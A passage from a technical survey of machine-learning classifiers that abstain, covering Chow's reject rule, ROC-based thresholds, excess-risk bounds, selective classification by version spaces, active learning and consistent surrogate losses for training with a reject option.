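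Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, derived the two slopes for general costs. Since a measured ROC curve is jagged, he replaced it with its convex hull, which fills in the dips so that the slope falls steadily along the curve. He tested the method on a public dataset of 768 women of Pima Indian heritage, 268 of whom had diabetes, using a neural network and seven sets of costs. In four of the seven, guessing was always better than rejecting, because a false alarm was only 12.5 units worse than a reject, while a correct answer was at least 37.5 units better. In the setting with the highest error costs, the system rejected 70% of the diabetic women and 57% of the healthy ones, and its average utility rose from −40.0 to −26.1. These figures are based on little data, since he drew the ROC curve from only about 77 women and tested on about 77 others.

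Pietraszek worked out when rejecting is worthwhile if a referral costs the same for every input and correct answers cost nothing. If the two kinds of error cost u and v, a referral must cost no more than uv/(u + v). In the medical example from the previous section, where a missed disease cost 100 and a false alarm 10, the limit is 9.1, so a further test is worth ordering for some patients if it costs 4 or 8, but for none if it costs 10. In his two bounded models, the best threshold can fall between two corners of the hull. He found that interpolating the threshold gave more stable results than choosing randomly between the corners.

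Hanczar and Zucker (2017), in *An approach to optimizing abstaining area for small sample data classification*, treat the posterior-based and ROC-based methods as equivalent in theory, but say that the performance of their own ROC algorithms depends directly on how accurately they estimate the curve.

### How much estimation error costs

None of this work established how fast the plug-in rule approaches the ideal, Chow's rule with the true posteriors, as the estimates improve. *Classification with Reject Option* (Herbei and Wegkamp, 2006) did so for two classes and an abstention loss of at most 0.5. It studied the excess risk, the expected loss of a rule minus that of the ideal rule.

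A simple case shows the reasoning. Let r(x) again be the probability that the most probable label is wrong, and suppose the estimated posteriors are never off by more than some small ε. The plug-in rule can then make a different decision from Chow's only if r(x) lies within ε of c. Even when it does, the loss is small, because answering costs r(x) and abstaining costs c, and these differ by at most ε. Therefore

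excess risk ≤ ε · P(|r(X) − c| ≤ ε).

The second factor is the share of inputs close to the rejection boundary. Statisticians limit it with a margin condition, which says that few inputs have an error probability close to c:

P(|r(X) − c| ≤ t) ≤ A · t^α for every t > 0.

Here A and α are constants, and a larger α means fewer inputs near the boundary. For two classes, this amounts to the form that Herbei and Wegkamp used, which limits how often the probability of the positive class is close to c or to 1 − c. Combining the two formulas gives

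excess risk ≤ A · ε^(1+α).

With α = 0, the condition imposes no restriction, and the excess risk shrinks in proportion to the estimation error. With α = 1, it shrinks with the square of that error. The two overlapping normal classes from the previous section have α = 1. At c = 0.2, about 15% of their inputs have an error probability between 0.15 and 0.25. If the estimates are off by at most 0.05, the excess risk is therefore at most 0.0075, compared with an expected cost of 0.112 for the ideal rule. Halving the estimation error cuts this bound to about a quarter of its value.

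Estimation errors do the least harm when no input has an error probability near the rejection threshold c. In Chow's example with two overlapping uniform classes, the error probability is either 0 or 1/3, so at c = 0.2 any estimate of it accurate to within 0.13 gives the optimal decisions.

The result applies to any way of estimating the posteriors. Herbei and Wegkamp take the accuracy of the estimate as given and prove what follows for the excess risk, so the accuracy of a particular estimator needs a separate proof. The result also doesn't help with an error that never shrinks, such as the error of 0.2 in the scores of classes A and B above. More data won't fix that error if the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities.

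For one estimator, *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* supplies the missing step. It divides the input space into small cubes and uses the share of positive examples in each cube as the estimate. Suppose the inputs have D features and are spread over the whole space, and the posterior changes by at most L·d^β between two inputs a distance d apart, with β no greater than 1. With n labelled examples, the estimation error is then of order n^(−β/(2β+D)), up to logarithmic factors. The bound on excess risk is of order

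n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+D)).

When β = 1 and α = 1, halving this bound takes about four times as much data with two features and about 2,000 times as much with twenty.

Herbei and Wegkamp also studied choosing, from a fixed family of classifiers, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. This avoids estimating probabilities, but the search is hard to carry out. From 2008, researchers developed surrogate losses that make it practical.

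In *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning*, Denis and Hebiri (2015), like Pietraszek, objected to relying on a fixed cost c, so they limited the reject rate instead. Their plug-in rule sets its threshold using unlabelled inputs, because counting rejects doesn't require labels.

Their rule meets the limit only as the amount of data grows without bound. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* gives a version that meets it with high probability on a finite sample, by leaving an allowance for the gap between the measured and the true reject rate. For m unlabelled inputs the allowance is √(72·ln(4m)/m), which is 28 percentage points for 10,000 inputs and 3.3 points for a million. A designer who wanted to reject at most 10% of inputs therefore could not use the guarantee with only 10,000 inputs.

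## 2010 to 2021: Learning theory for classifiers that answer only where they are sure

With any finite amount of data, the plug-in rule can answer inputs that Chow's rule would reject. Some learning theorists wanted a stronger guarantee, that a classifier trained on a limited number of examples never errs when it answers. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) called a learner reliable if its "yes" and "no" answers are always right, and useful if it probably says "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs. Its learner builds up a complicated logical rule, such as the tax definition of a dependant, one simple step at a time. For each step it lists every formula that fits the examples, and it answers only where all the formulas agree. It also skips any later example on which an earlier list disagrees, so that mistakes don't pass from one step to the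 next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) set a similar requirement for learners that predict while data are still arriving. Such a learner may say "I don't know", but every prediction it makes must be accurate. The paper was motivated by problems such as reinforcement learning, where the learner's own exploration affects which examples it sees.

### Answering where every surviving hypothesis agrees

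In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener built a general theory of two-label classifiers that answer only where they are sure. The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, a fixed set of candidate classifiers, such as all rules of the form "positive if x is at least t" for some threshold t. They assume the noise-free case, in which some unknown member h* of H gives the correct label for every input.

After m labelled examples, the version space is the set of hypotheses that classify all of them correctly. The disagreement region is the set of inputs that at least two of these hypotheses label differently. The strategy uses any hypothesis in the version space as its predictor f. Its selector g accepts inputs outside the disagreement region and rejects those inside it.

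This strategy never errs. The true rule h* classifies every training example correctly, so it is always in the version space. Wherever all the hypotheses in the version space agree, they agree with h*, and so does f.

To guarantee zero errors whatever the true rule and the distribution of inputs, a learner must reject the whole disagreement region, so no other strategy with this guarantee can answer more inputs. Suppose a learner, given the same training examples, answers "positive" on an input x₀ in that region. Some surviving hypothesis labels x₀ negative, and it fits all the training examples, so it could be the true rule. If it is, and x₀ has any chance of occurring, the learner will sometimes be wrong.

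Unlike a threshold on a confidence score, the selector uses no probabilities. It also doesn't need new inputs to resemble the training data, since h* is right everywhere. The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that H contains the true rule. For example, suppose H contains only temperature thresholds for fever, and all the surviving thresholds lie between 37.8 and 38.0 degrees. If a faulty sensor reports 60 degrees, every surviving hypothesis predicts fever, so the strategy predicts fever instead of abstaining. Training data can reveal that H lacks the true rule only when no hypothesis in H fits all of the examples.

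### How many inputs the strategy rejects

The rejected share is easy to calculate for threshold rules. Let a be the largest training input labelled negative and b the smallest labelled positive. Any threshold between a and b fits the data, so the strategy answers "negative" up to a, answers "positive" from b, and rejects everything between them.

If distance along the line is measured by the share of inputs it contains, the chance that no training example falls within a distance u above the true threshold is (1 − u)^m. The average distance from the true threshold to b is therefore about 1/(m + 1), provided the threshold isn't close to either end of the inputs. The same holds for a, so the gap contains about 2/m of the inputs on average. With 100 examples, average coverage is about 98%, and about 96% of training sets of this size give coverage of at least 95%.

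An ordinary classifier that puts its threshold in the middle of the gap and answers every input would have an average error rate of about 1/(2m), or 0.5% with 100 examples. The error-free strategy thus rejects about four inputs for each error it avoids. El-Yaniv and Wiener also allow intermediate settings, where the classifier answers each input in the disagreement region with probability α. At α = 0.5, the threshold classifier would have 99% coverage and a selective risk of about 0.25%.

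For a finite class of |H| hypotheses, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|H|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

The proof covers every group of hypotheses that could be the version space. If the members of a group disagree on more than a fraction ε of the inputs, the chance that all m examples fall outside that region of disagreement is at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|H| groups, and adding up these bounds gives the formula.

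With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 93%, so the bound on rejects is 7%. For an ordinary classifier that fits the training data and answers everything, the bound on the error rate is 0.1%. The bound on rejects is larger because it grows with the number of hypotheses, while the ordinary bound grows with the logarithm of that number.

An extreme class shows why the number of hypotheses itself matters. Suppose each hypothesis labels one input positive and all the others negative. A negative example eliminates only one hypothesis. An ordinary learner can guess "negative" for every unseen input and be wrong on at most one. The error-free strategy must reject every unseen input until the positive one appears. El-Yaniv and Wiener used this class to prove that their bound is tight up to a constant factor.

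For linear classifiers, which separate the classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, coverage can stay at zero however much data the learner has. In one example, the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like a closing bracket followed by an opening one, and the true rule is a line that passes between them. A new point on the right-hand arc, between two training points, lies further left than the straight segment joining them, so a line can separate it from every training point on that arc. Another line leaves it on the same side as its neighbours. Both lines classify all the training points correctly but put the new point in different classes, so the strategy rejects it, and the same happens everywhere on both arcs.

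Yet learning to classify these points is easy. A standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote implies that, with 95% probability, every line that fits 10,000 training examples is wrong on less than 0.7% of inputs. The error-free strategy still answers none of the inputs, because at least one of these lines misclassifies each input.

The result is better when the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of normal distributions. With D features and a fixed δ, the share of rejects is guaranteed to be at most of order (log m)^(D²)/m. This bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/m once m is large enough, but the m required can be very large. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, the expression drops below 1 at about 5,500 examples with two features and at about 25 trillion with three. The real coverage may be much better than guaranteed.

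*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) gave a simpler bound using a quantity El-Yaniv and Wiener had introduced: the smallest number of training examples that would leave the same version space as the full set. For thresholds this number is two, because only the examples on either side of the gap matter. On the two arcs it is m, because removing any example would let more lines fit the remaining data. If n̂ is the largest value this number reached during training, the rejected share is, with high probability, at most a constant times (n̂ + log(1/δ))/m. The largest possible n̂ for a class is its star number, so a class with a finite star number has a coverage guarantee for every distribution of inputs. Linear classifiers with two or more features have an infinite star number.

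The strategy is easy to compute for linear classifiers. The learner adds the new input to the training set, first with a positive label and then with a negative one, and checks each time whether the classes are still linearly separable. It rejects the input if they are separable both times. El-Yaniv and Wiener also noted that this test can improve any other selector in the noise-free case. Accepting the inputs outside the disagreement region that the selector would have rejected increases coverage without adding errors.

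### Noisy labels

When labels are noisy or H doesn't contain the true rule, H may contain no hypothesis that fits all the training examples, and guaranteeing zero errors is then generally impossible. Let h* now be the hypothesis in H with the lowest error rate. In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), El-Yaniv and Wiener set a weaker goal, that with high probability the selective classifier should do at least as well as h* on the inputs it answers. Their strategy achieves this by giving the same answer as h* on all of those inputs. In *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015), Wiener and El-Yaniv called a classifier that agrees with h* in this way pointwise-competitive.

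The learner finds the hypothesis ĥ with the fewest training errors. It then keeps every hypothesis whose training error rate is within an allowance a of ĥ's, and answers only where all of these agree. The allowance is

a = 4·√(2·(d·ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and d is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for thresholds and D + 1 for linear classifiers with D features.

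The allowance is large enough that h* survives with high probability. Write R(h) for the true error rate of a hypothesis and R̂(h) for its error rate on the training set. A standard result limits the difference between the two to a/2 for all hypotheses at once, again with high probability. Since h* has the lowest true error rate,

R̂(h*) ≤ R(h*) + a/2 ≤ R(ĥ) + a/2 ≤ R̂(ĥ) + a.

So h* is among the hypotheses that the learner keeps, and wherever they all agree, ĥ gives the same answer as h*.

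The learner can apply this rule to one input x at a time. It finds the lowest training error rate among hypotheses in H that give x the opposite label from ĥ, and subtracts R̂(ĥ). If the difference is at most a, some surviving hypothesis labels x differently from ĥ, and the learner rejects x.

For example, suppose 20 training inputs are at positions 1 to 20. The first ten are negative except for number 4, and the last ten are positive except for number 16. The best threshold is between 10 and 11, with two errors. Forcing a new input at 8.5 to be positive moves the threshold below 8.5 and adds errors at 9 and 10, so the training error rate rises by 10 percentage points. Forcing an input at 3.5 to be positive adds errors at 5 to 10 but corrects the one at 4, so the rate rises by 25 points. The data therefore support a negative label more strongly at 3.5 than at 8.5.

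The two overlapping normal classes from Chow's 1970 paper show how this strategy differs from his rule. The best threshold is 0, with an error rate of 15.9%. The table gives approximate results for the class of thresholds with δ = 0.05, assuming that training error rates equal the true error rates.

| Labelled examples | Allowance a | Reject rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.6 points | 76% | 1.3% |
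| 1 million | 2.6 points | 23% | 9.2% |
| 100 million | 0.3 points | 7% | 13.4% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0% | 15.9% |

The selective risk rises as the data increase. With little data, the best threshold is uncertain, so the strategy rejects a wide band around 0, which happens to contain the ambiguous inputs. With unlimited data, the best threshold is known and the strategy answers everything, including inputs that are equally likely to belong to either class. Chow's rule at c = 0.2 rejects 33% of the inputs in this example even when the distributions are known exactly. A user who cares about the error rate itself therefore needs a rule like Chow's, because a classifier that matches h* makes the same errors as h*.

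The rejected share shrinks slowly here. The coverage guarantee of El-Yaniv and Wiener is

coverage ≥ 1 − B·θ·(2a)^β.

The constants B and β describe the noise. A hypothesis whose error rate exceeds that of h* by t must differ from h* on at most a share B·t^β of the inputs. In the example with two normal classes, β is 1/2. Since *a* shrinks roughly as 1/√m, the rejected share shrinks roughly as m^(−1/4). Cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as much data, compared with ten times as much for noise-free thresholds.

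The other factor, θ, is the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke had introduced in earlier work. Take all the hypotheses that differ from h* on at most a share r of the inputs, and measure the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree. The coefficient is the largest ratio of this share to r, over all r. For thresholds, moving a distance r in either direction covers 2r of the inputs, so θ = 2. On the two arcs, every point lies in some tiny piece that a line can cut off, so θ is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous.

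Finding the hypothesis with the fewest training errors is computationally hard when labels are noisy, so El-Yaniv and Wiener tested an approximation. They used linear support vector machines, which fit a separating line while penalising training errors, and set the penalty very high. To flip an input's label, they added the input to the training set with the opposite label and ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. They repeated this on 11 random resamples of the training data and took the median increase in error. They rejected the inputs with the smallest increases first instead of applying the allowance a, so the theoretical guarantee no longer held.

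They compared this score with the usual one for these machines, the distance from the separating line, on six medical datasets, using 100 training and 200 test examples in each of 500 repetitions. Their method did significantly better on five datasets and tied on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data that Tortorella had used, rejecting by distance never brought the error rate below 8%, while the new method's error rate fell steadily to zero as it rejected more. A likely reason is that the distance doesn't account for uncertainty in the fitted line. With 100 training examples, the line's slope is uncertain, and a small tilt can change the label of an input far from the training data even if that input is well away from the line. The flip test detects this, but takes substantially longer to run.

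Requiring unanimity is strict when labels are noisy, since a single surviving hypothesis can block an answer. In 2004, Freund, Mansour and Schapire studied a softer rule, which El-Yaniv and Wiener compare with their own. It takes a weighted vote of all the hypotheses, giving much less weight to those with more training errors, and abstains when the vote is nearly tied. If the best hypothesis has a 5% error rate, the 2004 bounds limit errors to 10% and, under some conditions, abstentions to 25%, plus terms that shrink with more data.

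### Choosing which examples to label

The disagreement region is also useful in active learning, where inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, so the learner chooses which labels to request. The CAL algorithm, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994, requests a label only if the input falls in the disagreement region. Outside that region, all the surviving hypotheses agree on the label, and in the noise-free case they are right.

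The chance that CAL requests the next label is therefore exactly the share of inputs that the error-free strategy would reject at that point. For thresholds, this share is about 2/m after m inputs, so CAL requests about 2·ln m labels in total. After 10,000 inputs, it has requested about 18 labels and locates the threshold as precisely as a learner that requested all 10,000. On the two arcs, CAL must request every label.

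In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener conjectured a formal link between selective classification and active learning. They proved it for the noise-free case in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (2012), showing that if the share of rejects shrinks quickly, the number of labels an active learner needs grows slowly. Combined with their earlier result for mixtures of normal distributions, this gave an exponential reduction in the number of labels needed for linear classifiers. Hanneke similarly notes that any bound on the size of the disagreement region converts directly into a bound on the number of labels requested by CAL, an active learning algorithm.

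### Abstaining at a cost just below one half

In these results, abstaining carries no penalty, and the learner must match h* wherever it answers. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy, and Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, later found that learning can be faster when abstaining carries a penalty just below 0.5, the expected error of a coin toss between two labels. A class with only two hypotheses shows why.

Suppose the two hypotheses disagree on a share s of the inputs. Exactly one of them is right on each of those inputs, so if the better one has an error rate of 1/2 − η there, the worse one has 1/2 + η. A learner that must answer on every input has to work out which hypothesis is better. About n·s of its n labelled examples fall in the disputed region, so it can't reliably detect an η much smaller than 1/√(n·s). If it picks the wrong hypothesis, its overall error rate is higher by 2ηs. In the worst case,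 the expected excess error therefore shrinks only as 1/√n.

Now suppose the learner can abstain with a loss of 1/2 − γ. If η is at most γ, abstaining on the disputed region gives no more loss than the better hypothesis would, so the learner doesn't need to identify that hypothesis. If η is larger than γ, the better hypothesis is easier to identify. The learner can measure both error rates in the disputed region, choose the hypothesis with the lower measured rate if that rate is below 1/2 − γ/2, and otherwise abstain there. If the measurements are accurate to within γ/2, the learner's loss is no greater than that of the better hypothesis.

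With an abstention penalty of 0.45, γ is 0.05, and about 3,000 examples in the disputed region give that accuracy with 95% probability, however similar the hypotheses are. Without abstention, distinguishing error rates of 49.9% and 50.1% with the same confidence can take about 1.8 million examples. If the disputed region is too small to contain 3,000 of the n examples, then s is below roughly 3,000/n, so a bad decision there adds little to the overall loss. Either way, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

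The analysis compares a learner that may abstain with the best hypothesis that must always answer. In this simple argument the constant grows as 1/γ², so halving γ requires four times as many examples. The advantage disappears when the penalty for abstaining is exactly 1/2.

### Large neural networks

These guarantees provide little information about a large neural network. The noise-free strategy needs a class of classifiers that training examples can narrow down. If a network can fit its training set plus any one new example with either label, the flip test finds no increase in training error for any unseen input, so the strategy rejects all of them. Such a network can still be accurate on new inputs, just as the lines between the two arcs are nearly always right even though the strategy has zero coverage.

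The bounds for noisy labels fail because of the network's size. Reducing the allowance a to 10 percentage points takes about 39,000 labelled examples per unit of VC dimension, or about 39 billion for a class with a VC dimension of a million. An allowance of 10 points is still large, because a network with 5% training error would have to agree with every network that has up to 15% before the strategy gives an answer.

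The computation is also impractical. The flip test fits a new model for every input it judges, so with 11 resamples, judging 10,000 inputs takes 110,000 training runs. For a large network, nobody can guarantee finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors, a problem Wiener and El-Yaniv acknowledged even for their simpler models. A faster substitute is to train a few networks separately and answer only where they agree. But those few are a tiny sample of the networks that fit the data, so their agreement doesn't prove that the rest would agree.

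The definitions of coverage and selective risk have been more useful for large models than the version space. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) connect their objective for language models to El-Yaniv and Wiener's selective classification, but they use a different abstention rule, which is close to the plug-in rule. Their system stops a model partway through an answer when the estimated chance that the answer will be correct falls below a fixed reward for abstaining. Guarantees for large networks have come mainly from treating the trained model as fixed and measuring its errors on held-out data, which avoids assumptions about its function class.

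## 2008 to 2026: Loss functions for training a classifier to abstain

Herbei and Wegkamp's alternative to the plug-in rule is to choose the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training data. This is hard to do because the loss on each example is always 0 for a correct answer, c for abstaining or 1 for an error. Suppose a classifier gives each input a score f(x), answers "positive" above 0.5 and "negative" below −0.5, and abstains in between. For a positive example, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the loss, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts the loss from c to 0. Most models learn by following the slope of their loss, which here is zero almost everywhere.

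Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, which changes gradually with the scores and is preferably convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one. A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also minimises the true cost. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, express this requirement as an inequality:

excess true cost ≤ ξ(excess surrogate loss)

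Each excess is measured from the lowest value any function could reach, and ξ is an increasing function that approaches 0 as its argument approaches 0. A surrogate is consistent if it satisfies this for every distribution of inputs and labels.

### A hinge with a steeper slope

The hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, fails this test when c is below 0.5. For labels y = ±1, it is max(0, 1 − z), where z = y·f(x) is positive if the score f(x) has the right sign. Let p be the probability that x is positive. The expected loss is lowest at f(x) = +1 whenever p is above 0.5, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. The ideal score therefore does not reflect how likely the label is, so no threshold on it can reproduce Chow's rule.

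Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, solved this by making the loss steeper for scores with the wrong sign:

- φ(z) = 1 − z·(1 − c)/c if z < 0
- φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1
- φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1

The expected loss p·φ(f) + (1 − p)·φ(−f) consists of straight lines that meet at f = −1, 0 and +1, and it never falls as f moves beyond −1 or +1. Its minimum is therefore at one of these three scores. At f = +1, a positive example has a loss of 0 and a negative one has a loss of 1 + (1 − c)/c = 1/c. The same calculation for the other two scores gives this table:

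| Score f(x) | Expected surrogate loss | Multiplied by c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | p/c | p | "negative" |
| 0 | 1 | c | abstain |
| +1 | (1 − p)/c | 1 − p | "positive" |

The third column contains the expected costs of the three decisions, so the score with the lowest expected surrogate loss always corresponds to the decision with the lowest expected cost, which is the one Chow's rule picks. At c = 0.2, for example, the slope is 4. An input with p = 0.7 has expected surrogate losses of 3.5 for answering "negative", 1 for abstaining and 1.5 for answering "positive", so the classifier should abstain. With p = 0.9 the losses are 4.5, 1 and 0.5, so it should answer "positive". At c = 0.5 the slope is 1 and the loss is the ordinary hinge.

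A trained classifier also produces scores between these three values, so it needs a threshold on |f(x)|. Bartlett and Wegkamp proved that with a threshold of 0.5, the excess true cost is at most 2c times the excess surrogate loss, and showed that standard convex optimisation can fit the classifier. Learning is faster under the margin condition from the plug-in analysis, which requires that few inputs have probabilities near c or 1 − c. For the simplest families in their theorem, the part of the error due to limited data then shrinks as n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)), up to a constant. At α = 1 this is n^(−2/3), so halving this error takes about 2.8 times as much data, compared with four times at α = 0.

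Because the slope contains c, changing the abstention cost requires retraining. Smooth losses avoid this. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), has its minimum at f(x) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the classifier should answer when |f(x)| is above ln((1 − c)/c). The same trained model can be used with a threshold of 1.39 at c = 0.2 and 2.20 at c = 0.1. Ramaswamy and colleagues nevertheless prefer hinge-type losses because smooth ones estimate p everywhere, while the decision depends only on whether p is below c, above 1 − c or in between. They support this by analogy with ordinary classification, where support vector machines were arguably more popular than logistic regression.

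### Separate functions for predicting and rejecting

All of these methods abstain where the classifier's score is close to zero. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) showed that this can go wrong when the family of classifiers is too limited to contain the ideal one. In their example, the inputs lie on a line, the best predictor is a cut at a point θ, and the system should reject every input below another point η. Thresholding the distance from θ can only reject an interval centred on θ, so it can't produce this region.

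This version of the example uses invented numbers. Inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Below 4, the label is equally likely to be positive or negative. Between 4 and 7 it is always negative, and above 7 it is always positive. The best cut is at 7, with an error rate of 20%. Here, c is 0.2.

| System | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cut at 7, answer everything | 0.20 |
| Cut at 7, reject inputs within any chosen distance of the cut | 0.20 at best |
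| Cut and distance chosen together | 0.14 |
| Cut at 7, reject everything below 4 | 0.08 |

Distance from the cut is the wrong score here because the inputs near 0 are the furthest from it, yet both labels are equally likely there. Choosing the cut and the distance together helps a little, but the system then rejects everything below 7, including the inputs between 4 and 7, which are easy to classify.

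Cortes and colleagues therefore learn two functions, each from its own family. The sign of the predictor h(x) gives the label, and the system answers only if the rejector r(x) is positive. The true cost is 1 if r(x) > 0 and h(x) has the wrong sign, and c if r(x) ≤ 0. One of their convex surrogates is

max(1 + ½·(r(x) − y·h(x)), c·(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0).

The first term grows when the system answers with the wrong sign, and the second grows as the rejector becomes more negative. With the best possible classifier and rejector, the expected loss is 3 − 2c times the smallest of p, c and 1 − p, so this surrogate reproduces Chow's rule too. Cortes and colleagues proved that the excess true cost is at most 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) times the excess surrogate loss. This factor is about 2 at c = 0.2 and about 18 at c = 0.45. In their experiments, a kernel-based version of the method notably outperformed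 Bartlett and Wegkamp's loss.

A separate rejector doesn't help if the predictor is ideal and its score is an accurate probability, because Chow's rule is already a threshold on that score. The rejector's advantage depends on how poorly the chosen family of predictors fits the problem.

### Many classes: a score with a threshold

Ramaswamy and colleagues extended the hinge approach from two labels to K. One of their methods gives each label k its own score and trains it with a hinge loss to separate that label from all the others. The ideal score is +1 if p_k(x) is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below. For an input with posteriors 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, all three ideal scores are −1, so they don't identify the most probable label. The loss is therefore not consistent for ordinary classification, but it is consistent for abstention at c = 0.5, where the right decision is to abstain when no label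 has a probability above 0.5.

They also designed a loss that needs only about log₂K scores for K labels. With four labels there are two scores, and each label corresponds to one combination of their signs. The system abstains if either score is close to zero. A problem with 1,000 labels needs ten scores, whereas a consistent convex loss for ordinary classification needs at least 999.

Their hinge-type losses work for any c up to 0.5. When c is higher, more than one label can pass the threshold 1 − c. At c = 0.7, for example, the threshold is 0.3, so labels with probabilities 0.40 and 0.35 both pass. The classifier then has to pick the more probable label, which it can't do with a separate yes-or-no test for each one.

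*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) trains one yes-or-no classifier per label, with a cost of 1 − c for a false "yes" and c for a false "no". The ideal classifier for label k then answers "yes" exactly when p_k(x) is above 1 − c. The system abstains if every classifier answers "no". This gives Chow's rule without estimating the posteriors.

The simplest option is to train an ordinary network with cross-entropy, the standard loss −log q_y, where q_k is the network's estimated probability of label k, and to abstain if the largest q_k is below 1 − c. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, proved for c below 0.5 that

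excess true cost ≤ √(2 · excess cross-entropy).

Cross-entropy is therefore consistent for abstention, and training with it doesn't involve c. The bound is numerically weak, since it guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.05 only when the network's expected cross-entropy is within 0.00125 of the minimum.

### Why a separate rejector is harder with many classes

Ni and colleagues also tried to extend the separate predictor and rejector to more than two labels. One of their losses generalises a two-label loss from Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Boosting with Abstention*. With label scores g_k(x), it can be written as

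[Σ_{k≠y} e^(−(g_y − g_k))] · e^r + c·e^(−βr),

where r is the rejector's output, and β sets how strongly the loss penalises rejection.

For a given input, the best label scores are g_k = ½·ln p_k. They reduce the expected value of the bracket to

S = (√p₁ + √p₂ + … + √p_K)² − 1.

The expected loss is then S·e^r + c·e^(−βr), whose slope at r = 0 is S − βc. If S is greater than βc, the best r is negative and the system abstains. To follow Chow's rule, the system must switch between predicting and abstaining where the largest posterior equals 1 − c, so S must equal βc for every input with that largest posterior.

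With two labels this is possible, because the largest posterior determines the other. At c = 0.2, an input on the boundary has posteriors 0.8 and 0.2, S is 0.8, and β = 4 gives Chow's rule. With ten labels, inputs on the boundary can have different values of S. If one other label has the remaining 0.2, S is again 0.8 and β must be 4. If the nine other labels share it equally, S is 4 and β must be 20.

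No single β meets both conditions. With β = 4, the system rejects an input whose top label has probability 0.95 if the other nine labels share the rest, because S is 1.71, above the limit of 0.8. With β = 20, it answers an input with two labels at probability 0.5 each, because S is 1, below the limit of 4.

Ni and colleagues proved a general condition that any smooth loss of this type must meet to be consistent. The condition is hard to meet because the best predictor's loss usually depends on all the posteriors, while the right decision depends only on the largest. Ni and colleagues noted that their result didn't rule out a consistent loss with a separate rejector, and they left open whether one exists.

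They checked the prediction on artificial data with eight classes, using logistic functions in place of exponentials. They tested two values of β, one expected to make the classifier accept too many inputs and the other expected to make it reject too many. The table shows the share of test inputs rejected after training on 10,000 examples per class.

| Cost c | Separate rejector, β set to accept more | Separate rejector, β set to reject more | Cross-entropy with threshold |
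|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25.4% | 46.4% | 33.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 23.2% | 28.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | 28.8% | 17.3% |

Cross-entropy came closest to the lowest possible cost, so its reject rates are a reasonable reference. At c = 0.05 and c = 0.4, one of the two separate rejectors rejects more than cross-entropy and the other rejects less, as predicted, but at c = 0.2 both reject less. The theory assumes that the functions can take any form, but the networks had only three hidden units, so this is not a pure test of the theory.

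On five public datasets, with networks of 50 hidden units, cross-entropy with a threshold beat or roughly matched the other methods. The separate rejectors did worst on the yeast dataset, with ten classes and 1,000 training examples. They rejected every test input even at c = 0.4, while the cross-entropy network answered some inputs and got 77% of those right. Results for Ramaswamy and colleagues' hinge method depended considerably on its threshold, so Ni and colleagues had to choose it by cross-validation.

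### An extra class for abstaining

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) instead gave the network an extra output for abstaining. Softmax turns the K + 1 outputs into positive numbers q₁, …, q_K and q_abstain that add up to 1, and the system chooses the option with the largest q.

Their general loss multiplies −log q of each option by a weight, which is the highest cost among the options minus the cost of this one. With the standard costs, the right label has a weight of 1, wrong labels have a weight of 0 and abstaining has a weight of 1 − c. The loss on an example with label y is therefore

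−log q_y − (1 − c)·log q_abstain.

Averaging over the possible labels of an input x gives

−Σ_k p_k·log q_k − (1 − c)·log q_abstain.

To minimise this while keeping the sum of the q's at 1, add a multiplier λ times that sum and set each derivative to zero. The result is p_k/q_k = λ for every label and (1 − c)/q_abstain = λ. Each q is therefore proportional to its weight, and since the weights add up to 1 + (1 − c) = 2 − c,

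q_k = p_k/(2 − c) and q_abstain = (1 − c)/(2 − c).

The denominators are the same, so q_abstain is the largest output exactly when 1 − c is above every p_k. This is Chow's rule.

For example, suppose the posteriors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 0.3. Dividing by 1.7 gives label outputs of 0.353, 0.176 and 0.059, and an abstain output of 0.412. The system abstains, as it should, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.7. If the largest posterior were 0.8, its output would be 0.471 and the system would answer.

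The derivation works for any c between 0 and 1, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues' hinge losses are limited to c of at most 0.5. The method suits existing networks because it needs only one more output and a different loss. In 2022, Cao and colleagues extended the idea beyond cross-entropy by showing that any consistent loss for ordinary classification can replace the logarithms.

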